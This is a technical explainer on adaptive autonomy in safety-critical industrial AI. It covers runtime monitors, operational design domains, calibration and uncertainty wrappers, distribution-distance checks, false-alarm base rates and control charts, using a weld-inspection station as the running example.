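# Adaptive autonomy in safety-critical systems: changing supervision and AI scope during operation

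## What adaptive autonomy means and what it can vary

Adaptive autonomy means changing how much an AI system may do without a person as conditions change during operation. Engineers use or propose it where an AI's accuracy depends on factors that vary, such as light, weather, network delay or the type of product on a production line. A component called a runtime monitor tracks these factors and checks whether the assumptions behind the system's approval still hold. When conditions worsen, the system switches to another mode, a named operating state often displayed as green, amber or red.

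Suppose a camera at the end of a welding line photographs each finished weld, and a neural network classifies the image to determine whether the part goes to assembly or a reject bin. If a lamp begins to fail and the images get darker, the plant can let the AI keep passing parts and have an inspector recheck a larger share of them, or it can stop the AI from passing parts and have an inspector judge each one from scratch. An amber signal on the control panel could stand for either response, but the two protect the eventual user of the part in quite different ways.

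The station is an illustration, but poor images do hurt such systems. In *Automatic weld seam segmentation for industrial quality control*, Garbin, Venturoso and Todescato (2026) trained networks to trace weld seams on metal specimens from a maker of operator cabins. They scored the results by mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 1, counting a seam as found when the traced and true outlines shared at least half of their combined area. Convolutional networks, the usual type for factory vision, reached 0.87 on images taken with a fixed camera, two spotlights and a black background. On handheld photographs from the shop floor, they scored 0.22 to 0.48. Lighting was not the only difference, since background and camera angle also varied and the shop-floor networks were trained on 35 original photographs rather than 51. The test sets were also small, with 8 and 12 images, and the task was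 to find the seam, which comes before judging its quality. A second test was closer to a change in conditions during operation. When the team gave trained networks close-up pictures from about 10 cm, the accuracy of every convolutional network collapsed, while networks of the newer transformer type kept much of theirs.

Plants can also deal with bad light without changing modes. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell at Silverline, a Turkish maker of kitchen appliances, where a robot arm moves a camera over extractor hoods and a network marks suspected defects. Reflections and shadows from overhead lights worsened the network's performance. The engineers added and moved lamps, fitted a polarising lens and retrained the network, which then reached about 85% accuracy. They accepted that figure for the pilot because an operator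 checks every region the network flags and decides whether to accept or reject the product. This check catches false alarms, which made up most of the errors. It is less effective for defects the network misses, because operators working with the cell looked at the product 82% less often than before.

### Conditions, stakes and the person's place

A system is safety-critical when its failure can injure people or do serious damage to property or the environment. The European Union's 2024 AI Act imposes strict duties on AI that serves as a "safety component" in road traffic, electricity, water and similar services. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains the term as a component whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service. Whether a function is safety-critical depends on the consequences of its failure, so one machine can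 have some functions that are safety-critical and others that are not. If a robot inspecting kitchen hoods misses a scratch, nobody is harmed, but the arm that carries its camera past a worker's head could injure someone. A system that inspects welds is safety-critical if the weld holds up something that people rely on.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which a system was designed and approved. The term comes from driving. The vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) from BSI, the British standards body, lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as possible contents, along with the presence or absence of particular road features. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020) gives the example of a car that may at first drive itself fully only on highways, by day and in clear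 weather. For the weld station, the ODD might specify a range of image brightness, a camera distance, and certain types of steel and joint. A failing lamp moves the station towards the edge of its ODD, or outside it, while every other component still works as intended.

People can oversee an AI's decisions in several ways. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and may interrupt, override or take back control. Sharma and Pursiainen treat this as the crucial distinction among forms of oversight, but they also describe two others. Some systems run without routine human participation, such as those that balance a power grid within milliseconds, too fast for a person to take part. In a crisis, people may instead take command at a higher level, setting the goals and limits within which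 the AI works. Sharma and Pursiainen expect infrastructure to switch between these forms, or to use several at once for different functions.

### Levels of automation

The older way to describe such arrangements is a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled submersibles and their mechanical arms, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides, acts and ignores the person. In-the-loop oversight gives way to on-the-loop oversight between level five, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and level six, where it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was a response to the popular notion that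 a system was either automated or not, and Sheridan and Verplank never meant it as guidance for designers.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and the level of automation may differ for each. At the weld station, the camera gathers information, the network analyses it, a rule turns the network's score into "pass" or "reject", and a mechanical gate moves the part. When the light fails, the plant might keep the camera and the network fully automated and hand only the decision to an inspector, who would still see the network's markings on the screen. A single automation level for the whole station would not show that only the decision had changed hands.

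Carmakers use six levels of driving automation, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation), defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Two details of this taxonomy also apply to other fields. First, the level belongs to whichever feature is engaged at the time, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip. Second, a person's role depends on what the design expects of them, even if they do something else, so a driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. A description of human oversight therefore covers the checking that the design calls for, and how much of it people perform has to be established by observation.

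### Who changes the level, and what to call it

At Silverline, the engineers chose a static division of labour between network and operator at design time. *Adaptive Automation* (Bernabei and Costantino, 2024), a review of 181 documents, sorts the alternatives by who has the authority to change the level of automation during operation. Automation is adaptive if the machine has that authority, adaptable if the operator has it, and hybrid if the authority can move between them. For example, a weld station is adaptive if it switches itself to amber when the image darkens, and adaptable if the inspector notices the darkening and switches it. The distinction affects how people work with the machine, and researchers have compared the arrangements experimentally. The terms are used loosely, though, and Bernabei and Costantino follow the common habit of calling every changeable arrangement adaptive.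 They found the idea well established in aviation and the car industry, with only a few applications in manufacturing.

Who may change the level of autonomy can also depend on whether the change tightens or loosens supervision. Basich and colleagues' system learns from experience which level suits each situation, but it must ask a person's permission before trying a level it isn't yet allowed to use. A plant could likewise let the monitor tighten the rules at the weld station automatically but let only a supervisor relax them.

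Adaptive autonomy does not let a system change its own goals. The weld station has the same goal in every mode, to keep bad welds out of assembly, and only its permissions and the checking of its work change. The word "autonomy" is nevertheless contested among safety engineers. In *Closing the gaps*, a study of safety assurance for automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) use "automation" throughout because "autonomy" could imply that a system can adapt its own goals. They argue that nobody should consider such a system for safety-related tasks in open, changing surroundings, because evolving goals would be even harder to assure. SAE International lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term, and the engineer Nicols explained in SAE Update (2022) that the word can mislead and carries its own connotation.

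### Two quantities: A(m) and H(m)

AI scope and supervision intensity need separate symbols because a plant can change one without changing the other. For a mode *m*, let *A*(*m*) be the AI scope, which is the set of actions the AI may take and the cases and operating conditions in which its output may take effect. Let *H*(*m*) be the supervision intensity, which covers what share of the outputs people check, how many people check them, how soon, and whether they do so before or after the output takes effect.

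At the weld station, *A*(green) might be {pass, reject}, and *H*(green) might be a second look at one in twenty passed parts within the hour. In amber mode, *A*(amber) might be {reject}, so the AI may still reject parts, but its "pass" no longer counts. A fallback, here manual inspection, must then handle the parts it does not reject. Neither *A* nor *H* can be reduced to a single number. One mode may allow the AI to judge thin sheet in any light, and another may allow it to judge all thicknesses but only in good light, so neither scope contains the other. It is also unclear whether checking every part the next day is stricter than checking a tenth of them before they leave the building.

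Basich and colleagues offer a formal precedent. In their model each level of autonomy is a set of constraints together with a form of human involvement. There are four levels: no autonomy, where a person acts; verified autonomy, where a person approves each action first; supervised autonomy, where a person stands by to intervene; and unsupervised autonomy. A function κ takes a situation *s* and an action *a* and returns the levels at which the system may perform that action in that situation. The permitted set at level *l* follows directly:

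*A*(*l*, *s*) = { *a* : *l* ∈ κ(*s*, *a*) }

Permission therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the level, and the notation represents an ODD through this dependence. For example, "change lane" may be in the unsupervised set on a dry highway at noon but not in fog.

The same model shows why it matters whether a check comes before or after the action. Let *T* be the probability that action *a*, left alone, leads from situation *s* to situation *s*′, and let τ be the corresponding probability when a person takes over. Then the probability of arriving at *s*′ is

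under verified autonomy: *P*(approve) · *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *P*(refuse) · [*s*′ = *s*]

under supervised autonomy: *P*(no override) · *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *P*(override) · τ(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

where the square bracket equals 1 if nothing has changed and 0 otherwise. A refused action leaves the world as it was. After an override, the world ends up wherever the person manages to take it, which may or may not be somewhere safe. For a weld the gap between the two can be large: an inspector who refuses a part leaves it on the bench, while one who finds the fault an hour later may have to pull it out of a finished machine.

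An approval gate is a rule that an AI's proposed action takes effect only after a person accepts it. Such a gate is hard to assign to just one of the two quantities. The action stays in *A*(*m*) because the AI's output can still take effect, and *H*(*m*) records that a person must accept it first. But the AI can no longer take the action alone, and if nobody is free to answer, the action is blocked just as it would be under a ban.

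A mode change can alter *A* alone. When the Silverline robot detects an obstacle in its planned path, the planning software finds another route or slows the arm. The original motion is no longer available, but the level of supervision stays the same. Ünal and colleagues present this as collision avoidance rather than as a mode, but it reduces the set of permitted actions.

When a self-driving car moves from unsupervised to supervised autonomy on a stretch of road where κ allows both, only *H* changes. The car may still make all the same manoeuvres, but a person must now be ready to intervene. Only *H* changes at the weld station too, if amber means that the AI goes on passing parts while an inspector re-examines half of the passed parts instead of one in twenty.

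A proposed hospital system, *ClinGuard* (2026), can change both. Its AI coordinates clinical workflows at one of three levels. At level 2 it carries out defined, low-risk administrative actions itself, at level 1 it needs a person's approval to carry anything out, and at level 0 it only drafts. If monitoring detects near-misses, spikes in delay, breaches of fairness limits or odd patterns of agreement, a "circuit breaker" lowers the level and sends the remaining tasks to human review. A drop from level 2 to level 0 empties *A* and raises *H* at once, whereas a drop to level 1 changes only *H*, on the definitions above, because the AI can still carry out the same administrative actions with approval.

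A "level" can describe *A*, what the AI may do, or *H*, how closely people watch it. *GATE-DT* (2026), a design for online retail, where the stakes are commercial, mostly uses levels to describe *A*. They run from no autonomous action through advice only and preapproved low-risk actions to wider action under specific policies. The upper three levels of Basich and colleagues mostly describe *H*. Two plants could therefore each report that their AI had dropped one level, while the AI in one of them might still be doing everything it did before. The central question about any adaptive system is whether a change of mode alters what the AI may do or only how closely people watch it. If *A* shrinks, protection depends on the fallback, but if only *H* changes, it depends on how many errors the extra checking catches in time, which can be calculated for the weld station.

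### From a failing lamp to a changed rule

Adapting to the dimming lamp involves five elements. The first is measurement, in which a sensor or statistic detects that the pictures have darkened, ideally before the network's errors reveal it. Second, a rule turns the measurement into a mode. A badly placed threshold will either miss the problem or trip every time a cloud passes the skylight. Third, the mode triggers a response, which changes *A*, *H* or both. The fourth is handover, the transfer of control between the AI and a person in either direction. In this example, an inspector who already has a full workload receives a queue of parts. Basich and colleagues leave handover out of their model for clarity, but a plant has to staff it. The fifth is approval, which means that someone must have authorised each mode, and the rule for moving between them, based on evidence. *Safe-SDL* (2026),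 a proposal for laboratories in which AI plans and runs experiments, sets a stricter requirement for raising autonomy than for lowering it. A safety incident lowers the level automatically, while moving from human-on-the-loop operation to bounded autonomy requires a record of typically hundreds of operations without an incident.

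## The measurements that trigger a change

When the network passes a weld, nobody yet knows whether the weld is sound. If an inexpensive instrument could determine this, the plant would use it instead of the network. A runtime monitor therefore has to rely on indirect evidence: the network's uncertainty, the difference between current and training images, the operating conditions, the health of the equipment, errors that later inspection confirms, and the state of the inspector. Each signal misses some faults that another would reveal.

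### Model uncertainty and its calibration

Many classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns a raw score *z* for each possible answer into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the weld network produces a raw score of 4 for "good" and 0 for "bad", softmax gives "good" a confidence of 98.2%. With scores of 8 and 0, the confidence is 99.97%. The formula does not take into account how often the network is right. Because the confidences must add up to 1, even a picture of an empty bench is classified as good or bad, with very high confidence if one raw score happens to be much higher than the other. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, point out that such confidence scores derive from the training data and so tend to be overconfident.

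A confidence is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that nine in ten of the verdicts with a confidence of 90% are right. Engineers check this on labelled images that played no part in training, and they can fit a correction if the scores are off. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated uncertainty and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Lower is better, and the score has three parts:

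Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

The variance depends only on the network's overall error rate. Unreliability is the gap between stated uncertainties and observed error rates, and resolution reflects how well the estimates separate risky cases from safe ones. A monitor that gave every weld the same uncertainty, equal to the overall error rate, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for changing modes, because its reading would never change.

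Calibration also holds only for conditions like those in the calibration data. After the lamp dims, verdicts with a stated confidence of 95% may be right far less often, and the score alone would not show this. One remedy is to train several networks on different samples of the data and measure how much their answers vary. But because the samples come from the same set of images, the networks can share the same gap and agree on the wrong answer.

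Some errors leave no trace in the network. When an object detector misses a person, it draws no outline around them, so there is no confidence score to check. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses such misses, including cases where the detector's internal signals look normal. It compares the detector with a separate, broadly trained model and treats a mismatch between the two as a warning.

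An uncertainty estimate also has to refer to a particular kind of error. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that follows another and estimates how much grip the leading car has. If the estimate is too low, the follower expects the leader to brake gently and drives too close. If it is too high, the follower leaves a longer gap than necessary. Only the first error matters for safety, so the system tracks the probability of that error and substitutes a worst-case grip value when it exceeds a limit. At the weld station, the corresponding quantity is the probability that a passed weld is bad, which can differ greatly from the network's overall probability of error.

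### The uncertainty wrapper

Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, has developed an "uncertainty wrapper" that estimates a network's uncertainty while treating the network as a black box. Kläs and Sembach introduced it in 2019. It attributes the network's errors to three sources: the model's limits, poor input quality, and use outside the intended domain.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes a method in which engineers first list conditions that could degrade the input, such as rain or a dirty lens. A *quality model* then measures each condition, for example with a rain sensor or a small network trained to recognise rain. For the weld station, the list might contain image brightness, blur, camera distance and steel type.

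A *quality impact model* then links these conditions to errors. It is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that the wrapper learns from cases with known answers. The questions sort the cases into groups so that those within each group have a similar error rate. One group might contain sharp, bright images of thin sheet, and another might contain dark images of thick sheet.

The engineers then calibrate the finished tree. They run fresh, representative data through it, count the errors at the end of each branch, and use a cautious upper limit on the error rate instead of the raw rate. Jöckel and colleagues set this limit at a confidence level of 99%. By the standard binomial calculation, a branch with no errors then gets an uncertainty of 2.3% if it has 200 calibration cases and 8.8% if it has 50, so part of the stated uncertainty comes from a shortage of evidence. Jöckel and colleagues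 cut off branches with fewer than 200 cases for one cell type and fewer than 50 for the others.

Separately, a *scope compliance model* estimates the probability that the input lies within the intended domain at all. For a traffic sign reader built for Germany, it could check the car's GPS position against the border. If the wrapper counts every output outside the domain as wrong, the two estimates combine as follows:

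*u* = 1 − *p*(in domain) × (1 − *u*(quality))

If the probability of being in the domain is 90% and the quality-related uncertainty is 5%, the total uncertainty is 14.5%. In *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme*, a talk on measuring the quality of AI systems, Adler illustrates the same arrangement with a rain sensor and a GPS signal that together give an uncertainty of 32% at a 95% confidence level.

Jöckel and colleagues tested the method on networks that sort cells in blood samples from 100 donors. For lymphocytes, a group of white blood cells, a constant uncertainty would have given a Brier score of 0.00468, where lower is better. A simple wrapper scored 0.00311, and 0.00286 when it also used the network's own prediction. All the samples came from the intended domain, so they left out the scope compliance model, and the result supports only the quality half of the method. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI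 model with dependable uncertainty estimates* reports that the institute has also applied the wrapper to an existing AI component of the engineering firm IAV.

The tree makes the estimates easy to inspect, but it also makes them change abruptly. Gerber and colleagues note that pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres can get very different uncertainties if the tree splits between those distances. They tried five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. All five reduced the jumps but required more computation and were harder to interpret. Random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising on the Brier score. A more basic weakness is that the tree covers only the conditions that someone listed. If nobody listed insects on the lens, an insect affects the estimate only if it also changes a listed factor, such as brightness.

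Uncertainty estimates from successive images can be multiplied together only if their errors are independent. A car approaching a traffic sign photographs it many times, and multiplying ten uncertainties of 10% gives a combined uncertainty of one in ten billion. That figure is wrong if the errors share a cause, such as a dirty lens that affects all ten images. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) discusses two other simple rules. Taking the lowest of the ten values favours overconfident estimates, while taking the highest can be so cautious that the system becomes unusable. The paper's own wrapper gives its decision tree information about the earlier images, such as the share that agree with the current answer.

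### Distance from the training data

Another signal is how much the current images differ from the training images, regardless of how certain the network is. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it differs substantially from the data the network learned from. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple detector for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The detector computes each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and flags the picture if any value falls in the extreme tail of the training data. If each check flags 1% of normal pictures, the four together flag between 1% and 4%, depending on how much they overlap.

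SafeML, a method first proposed in 2020, compares whole groups of inputs. For each feature it uses the empirical distribution function *F*(*x*), the share of values at or below *x*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, one of several it can apply, is the largest gap between the training curve and the current one:

*D* = max over *x* of | *F*(training)(*x*) − *F*(now)(*x*) |

Suppose the weld station compares the brightness of its last 120 images with that of its training images, on a scale from 0 to 255, and finds these shares:

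| Brightness at or below | Training images | Last 120 images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2% | 10% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 20% | 65% | 0.45 |
| 120 | 60% | 90% | 0.30 |
| 140 | 95% | 100% | 0.05 |

If no gap between these points is larger, the distance is 0.45. With 120 independent images from unchanged conditions, chance would produce a distance above about 0.12 only one time in twenty, so the station's light has really changed. With ten images, that threshold would be about 0.4, and a distance of 0.45 would be barely convincing.

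SafeML's inventors did not specify the number of samples or the alarm limit. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, worked out both for models that classify driving style in a simulator as safe, moderate or dangerous. They used a statistical calculation to find that they needed 91 samples, and they collected 120, which takes four seconds at 30 frames per second. Frames that close together are nearly identical, so 120 of them contain less information than 120 independent images.

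Inputs that the models misclassified lay further from the training data. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.019 for correct cases and 0.083 for wrong ones. For a recurrent network, it was 0.058 and 0.177. A limit of 0.05 would separate the two groups in the first model but flag most of the correct cases in the second, so each model needs its own limit. The team then tested limits on whole batches, counting a batch as good at 80% accuracy and as bad only if every frame in it was wrong. Even with groups this different, the balance of correct to false alarms was much worse for dangerous drivers than for moderate ones. For moderate drivers, the team found a suitable limit for every measure except the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *Q-SafeML* (2025) notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on machine learning uncertainty, cites SafeML, and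 that tuning SafeML's thresholds remains a challenge.

A distance such as 0.45 is not an error rate, but Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) shows how to estimate one from it. The engineers added blur and fog to traffic sign pictures, measured distance and error in 1,500 batches of 50, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve gave estimates of 0 to 0.11 on ten batches of ordinary traffic signs and 0.88 to 1.00 on ten batches of house numbers. House numbers are an easy test because no one would mistake them for traffic signs. For a person detector trained on everyday photographs, the estimates were 0.01 to 0.15 on similar photographs and 0.43 to 0.47 on street scenes. The demonstration does not compare these estimates with the detector's actual errors on the street scenes.

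Distance measures also have gaps. One bizarre weld among 120 shifts the curve by less than 0.01, so a method that needs a batch cannot protect against a single odd part. A feature-by-feature comparison also misses changes in how features occur together, such as when thick sheet that used to arrive in bright light now arrives in dim light. Dario and colleagues stress that a network may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones. They therefore reserve a separate category for monitors that check the network's inner layers or outputs for signs of actual errors.

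A monitor that compares today's images with last week's can miss slow drift, because each change is small and the reference drifts too. A fixed reference avoids this, but the difference grows so gradually that the alarm may come late. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relation between input and correct answer changes. For example, if a new customer accepts pores only half as large as the old one did, many of the network's "pass" verdicts become wrong, but comparing images cannot detect this because the images of the welds stay the same.

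### Direct checks of operating conditions

The simplest monitor checks whether conditions are within the ODD, such as whether the light is above its minimum, the speed is below its maximum, and the steel is on the approved list. Such rules are easy to read and test, and Dario and colleagues think they can be verified and certified. However, the rules need measurements that the camera may not provide, and an ODD usually includes conditions that the sensors don't measure.

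In the runway study, the ODD required clear daylight, no fog or rain, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone. The monitor checked six numbers for position and attitude against limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. It could not check the weather because the dataset held no weather records. When the researchers added artificial fog, blur and noise to the pictures, the six numbers stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the change. The brightness and edge checks exist for such cases. The study also showed that training data can match an ODD loosely, since only 7,868 of the 12,212 original training pictures (about 64%) lay inside the approach cone.

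An input can also fall within the approved operational design domain (ODD) but outside what the system has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a trained system as having only an approximate model of its ODD, which leaves parts of the domain inadequately covered. For example, a weld station might be approved for five kinds of steel but trained on images of only four. An ODD check would accept the fifth kind even though the system had no training images of it.

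*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) argues that connections between operating conditions, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility, are almost impossible to define beforehand. It proposes deriving the conditions from data. Some conditions are also hard to sense. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a study of automated trucks that drive between freight hubs, treats departures from the operational design domain (ODD) as inevitable in open surroundings and suggests that operators track how often the truck misses snowfall. A truck that fails to recognise heavy snow would keep driving as if it were still inside its ODD.

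*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) explores using vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, to recognise such conditions in driving scenes without special training. A monitor built this way would cover far more conditions than a rain sensor, but it would contain a learned model with errors of its own. *Defining Operational Conditions* excludes learned detectors because they would need their own assurance and, strictly, their own ODD.

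Conditions can also stay close to a limit. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a hypothetical vehicle whose ODD ends at a network delay of 250 milliseconds or a humidity of 90%. If the actual values are near these limits, the vehicle may leave and re-enter its ODD many times without anyone noticing. If a fault occurs while it is outside, whether it can still stop safely may depend on luck.

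### Sensor and component health

All the signals so far depend on accurate data from the equipment. Health checks look for missing or frozen images, old time stamps, a lamp drawing too little current, or a value outside its physical range. They need few resources and often identify the cause as well as the symptom.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes such checks for an aircraft that taxis by camera. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its heading error, the angle between its nose and that line. One rule limits the estimated distance. Another raises an alarm if the heading error stays above 10 degrees for more than ten seconds, so a brief glitch does not trigger a response. If the estimates violate a rule, a switch can pass control from the network to a fallback.

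This kind of rule does not catch a wrong value that is plausible. For example, one fault He and colleagues studied is dirt or an insect covering part of the lens. The camera still delivers pictures on time, and the network may still produce an offset within limits. A second, independent source of the same quantity, such as GPS for the aircraft or a light meter beside the weld camera, helps detect such faults because the two readings can differ.

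### Errors confirmed later

The most direct signal is the error rate on cases that people have since verified. It requires no assumptions about light, distance or confidence, and it is the only signal here that can expose concept drift. But verification takes time, and Naveed and colleagues report that correct answers are often unavailable while a system runs and that operators use drift in the inputs or outputs as a substitute.

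At the weld station, an inspector re-examines one in twenty passed parts. If the plant passes 1,000 parts a day and 1% of them are bad, the inspector finds about one bad part every two days. If the share doubles to 2%, the inspector finds about one a day. Chance alone can produce the same increase for a while, so several weeks may go by before anyone can be sure that the share has risen, and by then hundreds of bad welds will have gone to assembly. The inspector also misses some defects that show only when a laboratory cuts the weld open or the part fails in use.

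The choice of which parts to check can also distort the measurements. If the inspector re-examines only passed parts, the record omits good parts that the network rejected. If amber mode sends the doubtful parts to the inspector, the error rate among checked parts rises even if the network is as good as before. The plant therefore needs to check a random sample in every mode to keep the figures comparable.

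### The human supervisor

Responses that rely on checking take up a person's attention, so the supervisor's condition also needs to be measured. The simplest indicator is workload, which is the number of cases per hour multiplied by the minutes each one takes, divided by the minutes available. Forty cases an hour at one minute each occupy two thirds of an inspector's time, and at two minutes each they take more time than the inspector has. Other possible indicators are queue length, response time, the share of AI proposals the person accepts, and gaze direction.

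These readings are ambiguous. A short queue may mean that the inspector is keeping up, or that they are approving parts without looking at them. The Silverline operators looked at the product less because the cell had relieved them of work, but elsewhere the same change could mean that people have stopped checking. A long run of agreement may reflect a good network or an inattentive reviewer, and only planted test cases or a second reviewer can show which. Adler applies the principle that nobody should have more authority than ability, and names automation fatigue as a case in which authority exceeds ability. If an inspector is too tired to judge a weld, a monitor that tracks only the network's performance would still hand the part over to them.

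### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1% of inputs lie outside the domain, and that a monitor catches 95% of them and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 images, 100 are out of domain and produce 95 alarms. The other 9,900 produce 495. So only 95 of the 590 alarms are right:

*P*(out of domain | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%

A station that reacted to each alarm would leave green mode about once every 17 images, and five out of six of those changes would be unnecessary. This may be acceptable if the reaction is a quick second look, but not if it is to stop the line, in which case the staff will probably learn to ignore the signal. A car camera that takes 30 pictures a second would raise one or two false alarms every second at a 5% false alarm rate.

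The network can also misjudge an image that the monitor correctly places inside the network's domain. If the network misjudges 1% of the images inside its domain, it gives 99 wrong verdicts in the example. The monitor flags about five of these if alarms are no more likely on them than on other images.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common the problem is. Once the lamp is failing and half of all images are out of domain, 95% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. Alarms also rise from 6% of images to 50%, which makes a count over many images far more informative than any single alarm. Even requiring two alarms in a row would raise the share of correct ones from 16% to 78%, provided that the out-of-domain condition lasts for both images and errors on successive images are independent. This would lower the detection rate to 90% and delay detection by one image.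 Independence is doubtful, though, because an unusual but harmless batch of steel could set off a hundred false alarms in a row.

### Recent tests of monitors

The figures of 95% and 5% are optimistic for some faults. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated moon landing, with 20 faulty runs per fault. It measured how well each detector ranked faulty moments above normal ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), how many normal moments it would flag at a threshold that catches 95% of faulty ones, and how many steps passed between the start of the fault and the detector's first alarm. The delays were measured at each detector's own preset threshold, so the last two columns do not describe performance at 95% detection. Each run had 334 steps left when the fault began, so a run without an alarm counted as a delay of 334 steps.

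| Fault | Best ranking score | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay of best-ranking detector | Shortest delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Altered dynamics | 0.927 | 17% | 297 | 27 |
| Stuck actuator | 0.919 | 51% | 45 | 32 |
| Gradual drift | 0.869 | 49% | 326 | 81 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 85% | 323 | 73 |

The detector that best ranked drift above normal operation predicts the craft's next state and measures the prediction error. Its designers set the alarm threshold at the highest score seen in normal operation. This keeps false alarms rare, but the detector hardly ever raised an alarm for drift before the run ended. The fastest detector took 81 steps on average, by which time the drift was about 40% of the way through its 200-step build-up. Mild faults were much harder to detect than severe ones. For altered dynamics,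 the false alarm rate at 95% detection was 17% at the highest severity and 70% at the lowest. All eight detectors were nearly useless against delayed readings, which a time-stamp check would reveal immediately. Results from a single simple game are weak evidence for choosing a detector, but they show that a detector can rank drift well without raising a timely alarm.

A false alarm rate can also change between testing and operation. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots whose models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One monitor, set for 5% false alarms on validation data, had a rate of 26.5% in the evaluation. In the base-rate example, this would cut the share of correct alarms from 16% to about 3.5%. Another monitor, which compares repeated samples of the robot's planned action, had a false alarm rate of 2.3%.

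Robots that must run for long periods may need far lower false alarm rates. *RAPT* (2026) reports results for a humanoid robot monitor with the false alarm rate fixed at 0.5% per run. In simulation, the monitor's fault detection rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing method. Several competing methods separated normal from abnormal runs reasonably well overall and lost much of their sensitivity only under the strict limit.

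*RESCUE* also examines whether alarms come while intervention can still save the task. When the robots simply carried on, every monitor raised its alarm too late in more than half of the runs where the comparison was possible. This was partly because the chance of recovery often ended early. In one group of tests, alarms at random moments came too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

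## How traffic-light monitoring works in industrial AI quality assurance

A traffic-light monitor reduces its readings to green, amber or red so that people on the line can react without studying the measurements. Engineers decide where to set the thresholds, how to combine signals, how long a bad reading must last before the colour changes, and when the light can return to green. When faults are rare, most single alarms can be false, so these decisions largely determine whether staff keep trusting the light.

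### Thresholds and control charts

The simplest rule compares one reading with fixed limits. The weld station might compute the average brightness of its images every hour and show green at 110 or above, red below 90, and amber in between. Engineers can choose the limits by darkening test images step by step and noting where the network's error rate becomes unacceptable.

Factories also use an older method of setting limits, statistical process control (SPC), which distinguishes ordinary variation in a process from a real change. Its main tool, the control chart, plots a reading over time, with limits a fixed number of standard deviations (σ) above and below the usual mean (μ). Most charts use 3σ, and some add a warning limit at 2σ, which makes a natural boundary for amber. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 4.6% of healthy readings fall outside 2σ and 0.27% fall outside 3σ. With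 one check an hour around the clock, a healthy station would leave green about once a day and show a false red about once every 15 days.

Control limits can differ from limits set by accuracy tests. A very steady lamp has narrow control limits, so the chart may turn amber when the lamp dims too slightly to affect the network. In a hall where the light varies a lot, the control limits may be wide enough to include images that the network can't read. A plant can therefore use control limits for amber, as an early sign of change, and limits from accuracy tests for red.

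Control charts also work for errors that an inspector confirms later. If the station passes 1,000 parts a day and the inspector re-examines 50 of them, with a usual share of bad parts *p* of 1%, the upper limit is

*p* + 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.01 + 3√(0.01 × 0.99/50) ≈ 5.2%

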